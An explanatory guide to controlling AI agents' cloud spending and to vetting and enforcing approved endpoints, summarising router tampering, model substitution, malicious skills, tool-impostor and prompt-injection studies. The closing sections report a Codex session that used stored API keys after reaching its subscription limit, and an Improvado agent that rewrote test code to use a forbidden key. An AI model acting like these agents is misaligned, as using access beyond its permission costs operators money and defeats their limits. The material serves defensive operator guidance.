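CloudTrail, a log of activity in an AWS account, records a request to start a server or call a model within minutes. The cost of that request can take up to a day to appear in billing data, according to InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails*. The provider first has to collect usage records, match them to an account, and apply prices and discounts. Google Cloud makes its spend caps faster by estimating costs from list prices, without discounts. The actual costs are usually available within a day. A customer with a large discount may therefore reach a cap before their actual spending does.

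The agent can keep spending until the billing data updates, so the delay adds to the minutes in the earlier worst-case estimate. At $50 a minute, an eight-hour delay allows $50 × 480, or $24,000, in spending. The table applies the same rate to other delays.

| Delay | Where it arises | Spending in that time |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | Gemini caps set in AI Studio | $500 |
| 8 hours | Shorter usual gap between AWS Budgets updates | $24,000 |
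| 12 hours | Longer usual gap between AWS Budgets updates | $36,000 |
| 24 hours | Longest data delay AWS gives for anomaly detection | $72,000 |

These figures apply only if something stops the agent as soon as the data arrives. If the control only sends an alert, the operator also pays for the calls the agent makes before someone responds.

A lower limit can compensate for a short delay. To lose no more than $2,000 at $50 a minute with a ten-minute delay, the operator should set the limit at $1,500. With an eight-hour delay, no limit is low enough, because the agent could pass $2,000 in 40 minutes. The operator would have to slow the spending to about $4 a minute.

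Provider rate limits can do this indirectly. Anthropic's lowest standard limits allow 2 million uncached input tokens and 400,000 output tokens a minute on most models. At the $3 and $15 per million used in earlier examples, that permits spending of $12 a minute, and the highest standard limits permit $60. Actual spending could be higher, since text read from the cache doesn't count towards the limit and many models have separate limits. Customers can set lower limits for a workspace. Limits set at a fifth of the lowest standard ones would permit $2.40 a minute, or $1,152 in eight hours, plus the cost of any text read from the cache.

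Anthropic also has "ramp limits" on how quickly an organization's use of a model can grow. They slow a sudden burst, but they rise as usage rises, so a run that speeds up gradually may never hit them.

### Signals that come before the bill

Logs are available sooner than bills, so an operator can watch what the agent does instead of what it costs. For an agent that can rent equipment, the clearest signal is a new server. If the agent's account should never contain a large server, a single request for one justifies an alert. A policy that refuses the request, like the one that would have stopped the DN42 agent, is better still.

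Call rates are useful when the operator compares them with the normal rate. In an example from AWS re:Post's *Real-Time Spend Governance for Amazon Bedrock with an Autonomous Spend Agent*, a monitoring agent finds a user whose requests each lead to 22 tool calls instead of the usual 3. The number of calls per request is more informative than the total number of calls, which also rises when more people use the service.

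Even a log-based alert can be slow if it runs on a schedule. Splunk's *AWS Bedrock Claude excessive use of tokens* describes a rule that runs every hour and examines calls made between 10 and 70 minutes earlier. At $50 a minute, an agent could spend between $500 and $3,500 before the rule examined its first calls. The rule is off by default and works only if the customer has also set Bedrock to log calls.

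The host can detect a retry loop by comparing each call's tool name and arguments with those of recent calls. Some repetition is legitimate, since an agent waiting for a large file conversion might check its status twenty times. The host should also compare the results, and stop or ask for help when the same call has returned the same error, for example, three times.

An alert on prompt size can catch a long run even when every call is different. If prompts in successful runs usually stay below 50,000 tokens, the alert could be set at 75,000. In the first section's uncached example, it would go off at the 50th call, after about $5.81 had been spent, compared with $22.88 for a hundred calls.

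An operator can connect such signals to a control that blocks further calls. AWS re:Post's *How to enforce per-user spending limits on Amazon Bedrock* offers two designs. One uses billing records, costs about $3.50 a month to run and has a delay of around an hour. The other uses call logs, costs about $15.50 a month and works in near real time. If an agent is spending $50 a minute, stopping it about 15 seconds sooner would save the extra $12.

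### Why limits have failed

Faster billing data would have prevented only some of the reported failures. In May 2026, The Register reported a $30,000 Bedrock bill that AWS's anomaly detection had missed. A gap in coverage may explain this better than a delay. The tool excluded products sold through AWS's marketplace, so it didn't monitor third-party models on Bedrock, such as Claude, until AWS added them on August 19 (AWS, 2026). Before then, a customer could easily have turned it on and assumed that it covered the whole bill.

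InfoQ reports another large Bedrock bill, in which attackers took access keys from a three-person agency's server and ran up $14,000 in charges in one day. The agency normally paid AWS $10 to $15 a month. Delayed billing gave the attackers time, and the keys let them use every model on Bedrock. The agency's chatbot needed only Haiku, one of Anthropic's cheaper models, so narrower permissions would have blocked access to the expensive ones.

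Two posts on Google's developer forum describe Gemini spending caps that failed. Both are users' own accounts, which outsiders can't check against Google's records. In *[WARNING] Deep Research Max stuck in 92h loop, spend cap failed*, a user with an €8 cap gave a research agent a document of about 65,000 tokens. The agent reported an error and showed no charge, but four days later the user was €138 overdue. The agent had apparently kept running for 92 hours and processed more than 26 million input tokens, equivalent to reading the document 400 times. Google warns that agent sessions can exceed a project cap, but a customer who had read about a ten-minute delay would be unlikely to expect a four-day one.

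The second post, David's *~500$ in unauthorized Gemini API charges from a Vite-built client bundle*, reports charges of €1,006.55 against a €600 limit. The title suggests that website code had exposed the API key to visitors' browsers, so an outsider probably made the calls. A ten-minute delay could account for the excess only if the calls cost about €40 a minute. Either they did, or the cap took effect much later than Google's documentation suggests.

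A larger Google Cloud bill, of about $18,000, resulted from an attack and a limit that rose automatically. Tom's Hardware's *Google Cloud customer wakes up to $18,000+ bill despite $7 budget* describes the case of Jesse Davies, an AI consultant in Australia. His $7 budget was only an alert. Months earlier, he had published a web service with a Gemini key stored inside it. The attacker sent more than 60,000 requests through the service's proxy, which attached the key to them, so the attacker didn't need to steal it.

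The account also had a $2,000 maximum, but when spending passed $1,000, Google moved it to a tier with a maximum of at least $20,000. By the time Davies saw the alert the next morning, Google had charged A$10,000 to a credit card, and it charged another A$15,000 during a conversation with support. Google appears to have waived the bill later.

Google bases these tiers partly on how much a customer has paid, so an attack can help the account qualify for a higher limit. OpenAI can also move an organization to a higher tier as its spending grows, but its *Troubleshooting API rate limits and 429 errors* says a higher rate limit doesn't necessarily mean a higher monthly limit. A project cap the customer sets is safer than the tier's maximum. It stays in place until the customer changes it, according to Google's *Giving you more transparency and control over your Gemini API costs*.

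Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *This CEO was out to dinner when he caught his AI agent* that Branden Jenkins, chief executive of the software company Maxio, had set a token wallet to buy another $1,000 of credit each time it ran out. The recharge worked as configured, and a weekend of coding with Claude cost $1,000. Jenkins discovered this when he looked at a usage dashboard during dinner. Smaller refills with a monthly maximum would have forced him to decide much earlier whether to continue.

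Slow overruns can go unnoticed even when the billing data is good enough to reveal them. Amazon spent $1.8 million on an internal project that used Claude to match authors with product listings, and took five months to notice that it was 860% over budget, according to Jacobs in *Amazon spent $1.8 million on a failed AI project*. Those figures imply a budget of about $187,500 and average spending of roughly $12,000 a day. Even an alert that came a day late would have saved most of the money if someone had acted on it.

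### The case for soft limits

OpenAI warns that its hard limit can also interrupt production traffic. When a prepaid Gemini balance reaches zero, Google stops every key in every project linked to that billing account, so an experimental agent that uses up the balance could take a company's customer service offline. Some customers would rather pay for the extra usage than risk an outage. In a forum post objecting to Google's mandatory caps, Donald, in *Why "[Billing Update] Gemini API usage tier updates and billing caps*, asks why Google can't simply charge for it.

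The right choice depends on how much an interruption would cost. Suppose a service earns $500 an hour, and a limit wrongly shuts it down for eight hours overnight. The loss is $4,000, which an agent spending $50 a minute would run up in 80 minutes. Interrupting an agent that prepares internal reports costs far less, so a hard limit is clearly better there. An operator can put the service and the agent in separate projects and enforce a hard limit only on the agent's project, but if the projects share a prepaid balance, either one could still exhaust it and stop both.

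Limits can also reduce service in stages. HKU SPACE's *Tokenomics at scale* describes a system built by Jamf, which makes software for managing Apple devices. The system removes access to costly models first and leaves a cheap one available. This lets people keep working, but a runaway agent can also keep spending at the lower price, so the cheap model needs a limit too.

Exact caps are also difficult for providers to build. A provider may be handling thousands of one customer's calls on different machines. To guarantee that the calls never exceed a limit, it would have to reserve money for each one from a shared total, which would cause the same delays and unnecessary refusals as a host's own reservations. In the forum thread *Project limits not being respected*, one user guesses that OpenAI dropped its earlier hard limit because usage data was delayed. The difficulty of building exact caps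 can reasonably explain an overshoot of a few minutes, but it is a less convincing explanation for a delay of a day, since Google can act on estimates and AWS now plans to check budgets before each request.

### Responding to a live overrun

When an agent is already overspending, the operator should stop the run and everything it has started, including sub-agents, background scripts, scheduled jobs that would restart it, and any session running on the provider's machines. Deleting a conversation may not end such a session, as the user with the 92-hour loop found. Anthropic's *How do I pay for my Claude API usage?* also says that customers still pay for a request that was on track to succeed when their program disconnected.

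The next step is to revoke every key the run could use, including keys for cloud accounts and outside services, and to turn off automatic recharge. If a stolen key caused the overrun, this step comes first, because the operator has no run to stop. If a public web service holds the key, as in Davies's case, the operator should also take the service offline.

Charges may continue to appear after the keys are deleted. One developer saw a Gemini bill grow by $200 in 20 minutes after deleting all the keys, according to PPC Land's *Google finally adds Gemini API spend caps after billing chaos hit devs*. The call log can show whether such charges are for earlier usage billed late or for new usage that still needs to be stopped.

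Revoking a key doesn't stop the servers started with it. The operator should check every region the agent could use, stop the servers, copy any logs stored on them, and then delete them along with their disks and any other parts that are billed. If a stopped server belongs to an AWS Auto Scaling group, which keeps a chosen number of servers running, AWS will start a replacement. The operator then has to delete the group or remove its permission to start servers.

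The operator should also save the host's record of calls, the provider's activity logs, request identifiers, alerts and copies of the billing page, all with times and time zones. These records help find the cause and are the main evidence in a dispute. It is best to contact the provider promptly, explain when the overrun began and what the operator did to stop it, and ask for a review of the charges.

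Refunds are uncertain. AWS reduced the DN42 operator's bill by about 70%, while the user with the €8 cap reports only a partial adjustment. Credits bought from Anthropic are non-refundable, and Jenkins complained that Claude has no button for disputing a charge. A customer probably has a stronger case after a theft or a fault in the provider's system than after an agent used its permissions as intended. The operator should keep checking the bill for several days and restart the agent only after fixing the cause and confirming, with a small test, that the new limit blocks calls.

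## Vetting an endpoint before an agent may call it

Spending limits don't control where an agent sends data. A one-cent call fits under any reasonable cap, even if it gives a stranger a customer's records or a password. To limit that risk, the operator has to check each endpoint before the agent may use it.

### What an endpoint can do to its caller

An endpoint can harm its caller in five main ways. It can record the data and credentials it receives, return false results, return instructions that the agent then follows, run a cheaper model than the one advertised, or charge more than its stated price. Recording is the hardest to notice because the reply can still be correct.

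False results can also pass unnoticed. *Attacks on Third-Party APIs of Large Language Models* (2024) describes how someone who tampers with a third-party service can add, replace or delete parts of its reply, which the language model will then turn into a fluent answer. For example, an agent's report would read just as smoothly with a wrong exchange rate as with the right one.

### Routers that read and change traffic

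Some of the best evidence concerns LLM routers, intermediaries that pass requests for language models to a provider. Developers use them to reach many models with one API key, to save money, or to get access in countries a provider doesn't serve. A router can read everything that passes through it, including the tool calls the model sends back.

In *Your Agent Is Mine*, Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026) tested 28 paid routers from online shops and 400 free ones from public communities. They ran a coding agent through each router in a sandbox and carried out every tool call that came back (Crosley, 2026, *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet*). They also planted credentials and watched for anyone using them.

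| Behaviour | Paid routers (28) | Free routers (400) |
|---|---|---|
| Changed a tool call to run an attacker's code | 1 | 8 |
| Led to use of a planted AWS key | 0 | 17 |
| Emptied a planted cryptocurrency wallet | 0 | 1 |

Two of the free routers hid their tampering. One passed on 50 requests without tampering before it began changing tool calls. The other tampered only when the agent was running without human approval and working on projects in certain programming languages.

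About 4% of the free routers led to misuse of an AWS key, and the true share could be higher, because a router can store a key and use it after the study ends. However, most of the sample came from Chinese-language marketplaces and communities, and it left out routers sold to large companies, so the rate is weak evidence about established providers. The study found no key theft among the 28 paid routers it tested, but a sample that small is consistent with a true rate of up to about 10%.

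Even an honest router can expose its users if it buys access from a dishonest or badly protected one. A user chooses only the first router in such a chain and can't see the rest. The researchers set up weakly protected relays as decoys, and other people's traffic soon flowed through them. The decoys handled about 2 billion tokens and exposed 99 credentials across 440 Codex sessions. In 401 of those sessions, the agent ran tool calls without asking for approval.

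### Paying for one model and getting another

Resellers also offer access to well-known models through their own accounts, often without disclosing where they send the requests. In *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), Zhang, Jiang and colleagues found 17 such services in the code behind 187 academic papers. They tested three in depth, with eight models at each, for a total of 24 endpoints.

The main test was fingerprinting, which compares a model's answers to selected questions with the answers of known models. Eleven of the 24 endpoints (46%) failed, and another three differed substantially from the official model. At two resellers, the answers sold as GPT-5 looked more like those of GLM-4-9B, a small open model, and one of the two charged the full official price.

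When the researchers tested the same method on endpoints whose models they knew, it wrongly flagged 3% of those serving the advertised model and missed 5% of substitutions. With a 3% false alarm rate, fewer than one of the 11 failures would be expected to be a false alarm. A fingerprint can't prove which model is running, but errors in the method are unlikely to explain most of the failures.

A matching fingerprint isn't enough either. All three resellers' versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash passed, but they answered about 37% of medical exam questions correctly, compared with 84% for the official service. The researchers suggest that the resellers may have run the right model with its reasoning reduced or switched off.

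Higher prices did not predict better accuracy, although 24 endpoints are too few to rule out a moderate link. One reseller charged about seven times the official price for Gemini 2.0 Flash, which a buyer could have caught by checking the official price list.

### Skills with harmful instructions

OpenClaw agents can install "skills", packages of instructions and files that other users publish on a marketplace called ClawHub. Skills show what can happen when an agent or its user follows a stranger's instructions, although they aren't endpoints.

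On February 2, 2026, VirusTotal, Google's malware-scanning service, reported in *From Automation to Infection* that it had analysed more than 3,016 skills and found malicious characteristics in hundreds. Some were carelessly made, with passwords in the code or excessive permissions. Others were deliberately malicious, including all 314 skills it had analysed from a single account. One, called "Yahoo Finance", contained almost no code, and no antivirus engine flagged it. Its setup instructions included downloading and running another program, which stole passwords on Macs.

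The security firm Koi Security found 341 malicious skills among the 2,857 then on ClawHub, or 12%, and linked 335 of them to one campaign, according to VPNCentral's *OpenClaw adds VirusTotal scanning to block malicious ClawHub skills*. Bitdefender's *Helpful Skills or Hidden Payloads?* puts the share at about 17% of the skills it analysed in early February. Neither figure measures a typical user's risk, because both count skills rather than installations. Checking a skill's publisher still seems worthwhile, since one campaign accounted for nearly all of Koi's cases.

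ClawHub responded by scanning every published skill with VirusTotal, as The Hacker News' *Malicious ClawHub Skills* (2026) reports. Between February and May, Unit 42, the research team at Palo Alto Networks, still found five malicious skills that the marketplace had not blocked. Scanning probably removes many obvious threats, but a clean scan does not prove that a skill is safe.

### How agents choose among similar tools

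An agent sees a tool's name, its description and the inputs it accepts. The tool's supplier writes all of these, so a dishonest supplier can copy a trusted tool or make false claims about its own.

*When Tool Names Are Not Identities* (Anbiaee, Dadkhah and Ghorbani, 2026) gave five models a choice between a legitimate data-fetching tool and an impostor on another server. It varied the impostor's name, description and inputs, and ran each version 50 times per model. The table shows the two most successful versions, which both had the same name and compatible inputs.

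| Model | Exact description: chose impostor | Exact description: asked user | Added claims of approval: chose impostor | Added claims of approval: asked user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 0% | 96% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 6% | 94% | 26% | 74% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84% | 16% | 70% | 30% |
| Qwen3.7 Max | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

With the exact copy, no model chose the legitimate tool in any of the 250 trials, even though half of the requests stressed the trusted destination or the intended provider. But an exact copy gives a model no reason to prefer it, so the 100% selection rates probably reflect something else, such as the order of the tools. Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs* that GPT-4.1 used the first of two identical tools in 80% of cases and the second in 14%.

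When the impostor had the legitimate tool's name but an unrelated description and incompatible inputs, the models chose it in at most 2% of trials. Asking the user, as Claude Sonnet 5 tended to do, is safer than guessing, but it helps only if the user is present and can tell the tools apart.

A model may favor a tool because its description names a well-known developer, even though the model can't check the claim. Faghih and colleagues added the words "Developed by Google" to the description of one of two otherwise identical tools. GPT-4.1 then used that tool 1.43 times as often as the other, but Qwen2.5-7B showed no preference. When the added text instead called the tool the most effective and told the model to use it whenever possible, both models used it more than seven times as often as the other.

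Small technical details can affect a model's choice of tool more than the supplier's name does. *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?* (Li, Qiao and Gao, 2026) changed one part of a tool's listing at a time and tested five models on five tasks. The layout and names of the inputs had the largest and most consistent effect. In a choice between two email tools, renaming one tool's recipient field from "to" to "recipient_id" cut its share of selections to between 1% and 10%. Changing the server's name had a weaker effect, which sometimes favoured the less common name. The study did not compare trusted companies with unknown ones, so it doesn't rule out an effect of reputation.

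Sellers in marketplaces can exploit language models' preferences. Li, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Five Attacks on x402 Agentic Payment Protocol*, simulated a directory of paid services and added a listing written to appeal to language models. Three models chose it in 69% to 72% of cases. When they instead added ordinary-looking fake listings, a single fake was chosen 27.5% of the time, and five together were chosen 60.2% of the time.

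### What a little speed is worth

None of these experiments tested whether an agent would choose an unvetted endpoint just because it was faster, and neither the router study nor the skill audits report such a case. This failure is therefore still a prediction, based on an agent whose objective gives no weight to risk. A real case would be hard to recognise, because a log records which endpoint the agent called but not why.

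The trade itself is easy to work out. Suppose an unvetted service answers 40 milliseconds faster than the approved one, and the agent makes 100,000 calls. It saves 4,000 seconds, or 67 minutes. At $10 an hour, that is worth about $11. If the service needs a key whose theft would cost $50,000, the break-even chance of a breach is

$11.11 / $50,000 = 0.022%

or about 1 in 4,500 over the whole period. Any higher chance cancels the gain. If the calls run in parallel, or overnight with nobody waiting, the time saved is worth even less.

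Testing can't show that the risk is this low. Even finding no thefts among 13,500 similar services would only just support a rate below 0.022% at the usual 95% confidence level. Reducing the possible loss is more practical.

| Cost if the key is stolen | Break-even chance of a breach |
|---|---|
| $50,000 | 0.022% |
| $500 | 2.2% |
| $20 | 56% |

The faster service is a much easier choice if the key has a strict $20 limit and gives access to nothing else. These restrictions reduce only the risk from the key. If the calls also contain confidential data, the operator has to consider the harm from exposing it too.

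### The vetting procedure

Consider the table-extraction service from the first section, to which the agent wants to send a supplier's contract.

The operator should first identify who runs the service by finding a legal name, a contact address and terms of use on the company's own site, then record the exact network address from its documentation. A tool description or search result isn't enough, because an impostor can write either. If the service is a router, the operator also needs to know which companies it forwards requests to. Individuals with no clear public identity ran 15 of the 17 resellers that Zhang and colleagues identified, which would leave a customer with little recourse after a leak.

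Next, the operator should list the data and keys the endpoint will receive. The table service needs the pages that contain tables, but probably not the supplier's bank details. A model router receives the whole conversation. The operator should also ask how long the service keeps data and who else can see it, and give the service a separate key with as few permissions as possible.

The next step is to test the endpoint with questions whose answers are known. The tests should use invented documents, because testing with the real contract would expose it. The questions must also be hard enough to reveal a weaker service. Zhang and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B, which one reseller appeared to substitute for GPT-4o mini, scored almost as well on a set of science questions (43% against 45%) but much worse on competition mathematics (3% against 14%).

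A few tests can miss an occasional fault. If 2% of replies are wrong at random, 50 tests have a 36% chance of finding no errors, and it takes 149 tests to reduce that chance to 5%. A dishonest service can also behave well until testing ends, as the router that waited for 50 requests did. The operator can plant a credential that has no real access and raises an alert if anyone uses it.

The test replies also show what a normal reply looks like, so the operator can limit the size and format of later ones. The table service should return rows and columns, perhaps no more than 50 kilobytes per page, and the host should reject anything else. A table cell can still contain an instruction, so the agent should treat the contents as data and never follow instructions in them.

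The fifth step is to confirm the price and the billing unit. If the service charges one cent a page, 100 ten-page test documents should cost $10. A bill of $12 might mean the service charges for failed attempts or counts pages differently. The operator should also ask whether there is a minimum charge and how much notice the company gives before raising prices.

Next, the operator should pin the version wherever possible. For a model, the operator can request a dated version instead of the newest one. *BiasBusters* (2025) reports that a provider silently updated a model during an experiment, so one of the later runs used a different version from the others. For an MCP tool, the operator can save a copy of its name, description and inputs, and suspend approval if any of them changes.

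An old version can have security faults, though. Crosley describes a fault in LiteLLM, the gateway in Khan's tests, that let any logged-in user make it send its provider keys to an address they chose. The fault affected every final release before August 9, 2026. The operator should subscribe to security notices for any software or service it keeps at a fixed version.

The last step is to schedule rechecks. Four of the 17 resellers had closed by the time Zhang and colleagues finished their paper, and a service can change owners or models without announcing it. For resold models, the researchers recommend repeating a few fingerprint questions every day or every few thousand requests. Mixing these questions into normal traffic is sensible, because a provider could recognise a standard test and use the advertised model only for that test. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) analyses this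 kind of evasion. For an ordinary service from a known company, it may be enough to check every three months and whenever its terms, price or address change.

The operator can then choose one of three outcomes.

| Outcome | When it fits | What the agent may send |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | The company is known, its terms are acceptable and the tests went well | Only the data and keys on the list |
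| Approved for public data only | The results are good, but the company's identity or handling of data is unclear | Published material, with no valuable keys |
| Refused | The service gave false answers, returned unexpected instructions, misused a key or charged without explanation | Nothing |

If the table service passes its tests but its provider is unidentified, the operator could let the agent send it published annual reports but not contracts. Even public documents carry some risk, because sending a series of reports about one firm may reveal that the operator plans to buy it. The known-answer tests matter just as much with public data, because the service's replies are no more reliable.

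### Services that agents find and pay for themselves

This procedure could take a person several hours, but x402 lets an agent find and pay for a new service in seconds. Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, released the protocol in May 2025. AWS, Google, Cloudflare and Stripe have since built it into some of their products, according to *Free-Riding the Agentic Web* (2026).

The agent sends an ordinary web request. The server replies with code 402, "Payment Required", and a price, such as one cent in a digital currency tied to the dollar. The agent signs a payment and sends the request again. The server sends the payment to an intermediary called a facilitator, which checks it and records it on a blockchain. The server then returns the result. The agent needs no account or API key, so there is one less secret that a service could steal, but there is also no sign-up step, where a person would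 normally look at the company and its terms.

The payment itself can reveal information, because it includes the resource's address, a description and the agent's stated reason for buying. *Hardening x402* (2026) points out that the protocol doesn't require the server or the facilitator to remove or delete these details. An agent that writes "checking Acme before acquisition" in the reason field discloses the plan even if the data it buys is public.

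A payment can also go through without the agent getting anything. In a test by Li, Wang and Wang, someone who had seen a signed payment submitted it before the facilitator could. The payer lost a tiny amount of test money, and the server refused the request. *When HTTP 402 Meets the Blockchain* (2026), a study of facilitators in use, found widespread failures to follow basic security rules. Vetting an x402 service should therefore also cover its facilitator, and the operator should record the highest price the agent may accept and the wallet that should receive the money.

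### What listings and certificates prove

Agents can find x402 services in public directories, where a listing is easily mistaken for approval. According to Coinbase's *Configure discovery with the CDP SDK*, an endpoint must meet technical requirements to appear in the company's directory, Bazaar, and its description must follow a content policy. The endpoint becomes eligible after one successful payment, which a seller could presumably make itself. Coinbase hand-picks a smaller group to feature. Binance's *B402 Bazaar* says the company's directory lists a service within about 30 seconds of its first confirmed payment, with no contract or separate registration.

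| Evidence | What it shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Valid certificate | The connection is encrypted and reaches the named domain | Whether the domain's owner is honest |
| Basic directory listing | The endpoint met the directory's technical rules and received a payment | Accuracy and handling of data |
| Sanctions screening | The seller's wallet is not on a watchlist | Whether the service works as described |
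| Many past payers | Many wallets have paid | Whether they belong to different people |

Some directories check more than others. Circle, a digital-currency company, offers a curated list of more than 600 services, screens sellers' wallets against sanctions lists and removes endpoints that stop responding. Other companies sell or give away trust scores. One such service is run by poteshniy, who reports in *Don't let your AI agent pay blindly* that about 14% of the endpoints it checked did not strictly comply with the protocol. The compliance check mostly measures whether sellers formatted their payment details correctly, which a dishonest seller can also do.

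A certificate can prove that the agent reached the right router, but the router decrypts the traffic and can change it before passing it on. Liu and colleagues propose that model providers sign each tool call so that the host can detect changes, but they found no major provider that did so. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) proposes running the router inside protected hardware that can prove which code it is running. The prototype blocked all four kinds of router attack in the paper's tests.

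Proving which model produced an answer is harder. Arbitrum Foundation's *The agent economy has a verification problem* says a full mathematical proof takes about 15 minutes per query for a mid-sized model. A newer method checks a random sample of the computation in milliseconds and has a high chance, but no guarantee, of catching a substituted model. Until providers offer a check like this, buyers have to rely on repeated tests.

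### When vetting is worth its cost

If vetting a service takes three hours of a person's time at $60 an hour, it costs $180. If the service saves two cents a call compared with the approved one, the operator recovers that cost after 9,000 calls. Savings alone can never cover the cost of full vetting for a single one-cent purchase.

Vetting every endpoint is also impractical. AWS's *Coinbase Bazaar via AgentCore Gateway* connects agents to more than 10,000 paid tools, and checking them all at $180 each would cost at least $1.8 million. But many endpoints share a seller. In April 2026, Li, Wang and Wang counted 13,760 endpoints in an x402 directory, and nine domains accounted for 88% of them. An operator could investigate those nine sellers once, then test only the endpoints its agents need.

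An agent limited to a strict list of approved services may miss a cheaper or more accurate one, and new companies will find it harder to win customers. Open discovery is most valuable for unusual tasks, where nobody knows in advance which service will help and the operator is least likely to have approved one.

One compromise is to let the agent search directories freely but not buy. It can propose a service and explain what the service would add, and a person then decides whether to vet it. If the agent proposes the same service in several runs, it is probably worth vetting.

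An operator who needs purchases made immediately could assign them to a separate agent with no private data, no valuable keys and a $5 wallet. The direct loss from a bad purchase is then at most $5, but a false answer could still do harm if the main agent relies on it. A person should check any result that affects an important decision, and the host should pass on only the fields the main agent needs, since a reply could contain instructions.

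Operators should also approve a second service for each important job. If the only approved service fails, an agent trying to finish the job may look for an unknown one.

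## Enforcing the approved list while the agent runs

Vetting gives the operator a list of approved endpoints, but the list is enforced only if some part of the system refuses calls to every other address. The easiest step is to write the list into the agent's prompt, which is worth doing because the agent will usually follow it and waste fewer calls. But when the list gets in the way of the task, nothing outside the model makes it follow the prompt.

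If an agent follows a rule in 99% of the runs where breaking it would help finish the task, the chance that it breaks the rule at least once in 100 such runs is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. A check in the software that carries out the agent's calls doesn't depend on the model's choice, provided the agent can't bypass it.

### One call through three checks

Suppose the operator has approved the table-extraction service from the earlier sections, but only for published documents, and the agent asks to send it a company's annual report.

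The host receives the request first, including the tool and its arguments. It checks that the address is on the allowlist, that the file comes from the folder of published reports, and that the price fits the remaining budget. If the agent had picked the confidential supplier contract, the host would refuse the call.

An approval to use a tool can be too broad if it doesn't specify how the tool may be used. Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, gives the example of an assistant that reads email and needs the user's approval to send a reply. If the approval covers the next use of the sending tool, whatever the message, an email with hidden instructions can make the assistant send private data first. That uses up the approval, so the host then refuses to send the reply the user wanted. If the approval covers only the exact reply, the host refuses to send the private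 data.

Dongol also proves that hidden instructions can't make an agent leak anything extra if the host permanently withdraws every tool those instructions could call by the time the agent first reads untrusted content. The proof assumes that each hidden instruction triggers a single call and that the agent's plan is fixed in advance, so it doesn't directly cover agents that choose each step as they go. The protection also blocks some legitimate work, because an assistant that loses its sending tool after reading an email can't answer it.

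If the host permits the call, the request goes to a network proxy, a program that all outgoing traffic from the agent's machine must pass through. The proxy checks the destination against the allowlist again. This catches traffic that bypasses the host, such as a request from a script that the agent wrote and ran. However, the proxy has less information about each request, because web traffic is normally encrypted. Unless the proxy decrypts the traffic, it can identify the domain but not the document. An approved domain, such as a file-sharing site, can also contain accounts that nobody has vetted.

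So far the request has carried no key. A credential service, which stores the operator's keys, now confirms which run sent the request and adds a key that works only for the table service and expires within minutes. The agent receives the table without seeing the key.

Cloud providers have begun to sell parts of this arrangement. According to Help Net Security's *Google puts new limits on AI agents*, Google Cloud offers a managed vault for agents' credentials and is previewing a way for agents to identify themselves to AWS, Azure and MCP servers without long-lived keys. Some outside services accept only permanent keys. The credential service can still add such a key without showing it to the agent, but the key needs its own spending cap.

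Each check limits the damage when another fails.

| What fails | What the other checks still stop | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A script bypasses the host | The proxy refuses unlisted addresses, and the script has no keys | The script sends data to an approved address that needs no key |
| The proxy allows an unlisted address | The host refuses ordinary tool calls to it, and the credential service adds no key | A script sends data there |
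| A key leaks | The proxy stops the agent's machine from using it at unlisted addresses | An outsider uses it elsewhere until it expires |

At the $50 a minute used in earlier examples, a stolen key that lasts 15 minutes allows up to $750 in charges, while a permanent key has no such limit.

The host should also check approval before each call, because an operator may withdraw it during a run. Ma and colleagues scripted 112 cases in which the authority behind an approved plan had changed, lapsed or become impossible to confirm. A system that relied on the original approval allowed the final operation in all 112 cases, while one that checked again before each sensitive step refused it in all of them.

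### The Codex session that used a stored key

*My codex session hit its subscription limit* (2026), a post on OpenAI's forum by a developer with the username dev112, describes what can happen without these checks. In mid-July, the developer split a large image and video analysis job among ten Codex sessions, all paid for through a ChatGPT subscription. Each session had instructions to keep working until its batch was complete. They prohibited using the ChatGPT website but didn't mention OpenAI's metered API, which the developer had no plan to use.

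One session reached the subscription's usage limit. Codex offered a choice between buying more credits and waiting until July 25, and nobody bought credits. The work continued anyway, through scripts the session had written to call the metered API directly. The scripts used a key from the settings file of the application in the same project, and a Google Gemini key from the same file. According to the developer's corrected account, the file was at the top of the project, several levels above the session's working folder.

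The billing records show 1,917 requests to OpenAI and 62.2 million tokens on July 19, costing about $453, or 24 cents a request. OpenAI recharged the developer's card three times, for a total of $329.25. The July bill came to $812.47 despite a $600 limit, which in practice worked like an alert. The developer couldn't calculate Gemini's share because the live application used the same key.

Codex's request log did not include these calls because the scripts ran as separate programs. A cap that counted only Codex's own requests would have missed them too. The developer found them on the billing page.

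The order of events is unclear. The developer says the session reached its limit and then wrote the scripts, but the line numbers cited from the saved transcript put some of the script code at the beginning and the limit message at the end. The session may have written the scripts earlier, and they may have kept running when the subscription ran out. Either way, the developer had not agreed to the spending.

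OpenAI's support staff told the developer that if Codex had run local scripts that used an API key, the calls would count as API usage. The company later said it was reviewing the case.

One forum member observed that the agent had, in effect, treated access to a key as permission to spend. An operator should assume that an agent may use any key it can reach, including one meant for another purpose. If the session hadn't been able to reach the keys, the scripts would have failed at their first paid call. Codex apparently reached the subscription through a different address from the metered API, so a proxy that allowed the first address and blocked the second might also have stopped the scripts. A host that checked only tool calls would probably have missed the problem, since running a script is normal work for a coding agent.

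If an agent needs a paid API to test the application it is building, the operator can supply a separate test key with a low spending cap. At 24 cents a request, a $20 cap would have stopped this session after about 84 requests.

### Improvado's rule against using a key

After the incident, dev112 added a rule telling agents not to use metered APIs and to stop when they reach a limit. The developer believes the rule would have prevented the charges. However, an agent at Improvado, which sells marketing-data software, broke a similar rule.

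Improvado was testing agents on a customer-service benchmark and intended every run to stay within a subscription it already paid for. The prompt included one line forbidding the agents to use a particular API key. One night, when an agent couldn't complete a run by the intended route, it rewrote part of the test software to call the same models through another company's API, using the forbidden key, which it found in a local settings file. Charges to the key came to $1,768 that night and $4,167 over five benchmark runs.

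The company then removed the key from the file. Daily spending fell by 99.4%, from about $278 during the expensive period to less than $2. Some of that drop might have happened anyway, since the comparison starts from a spike and benchmark runs eventually end. But the prompt had not stopped the agent from using the key, and after the removal the agent could not use it even if it ignored the rule.

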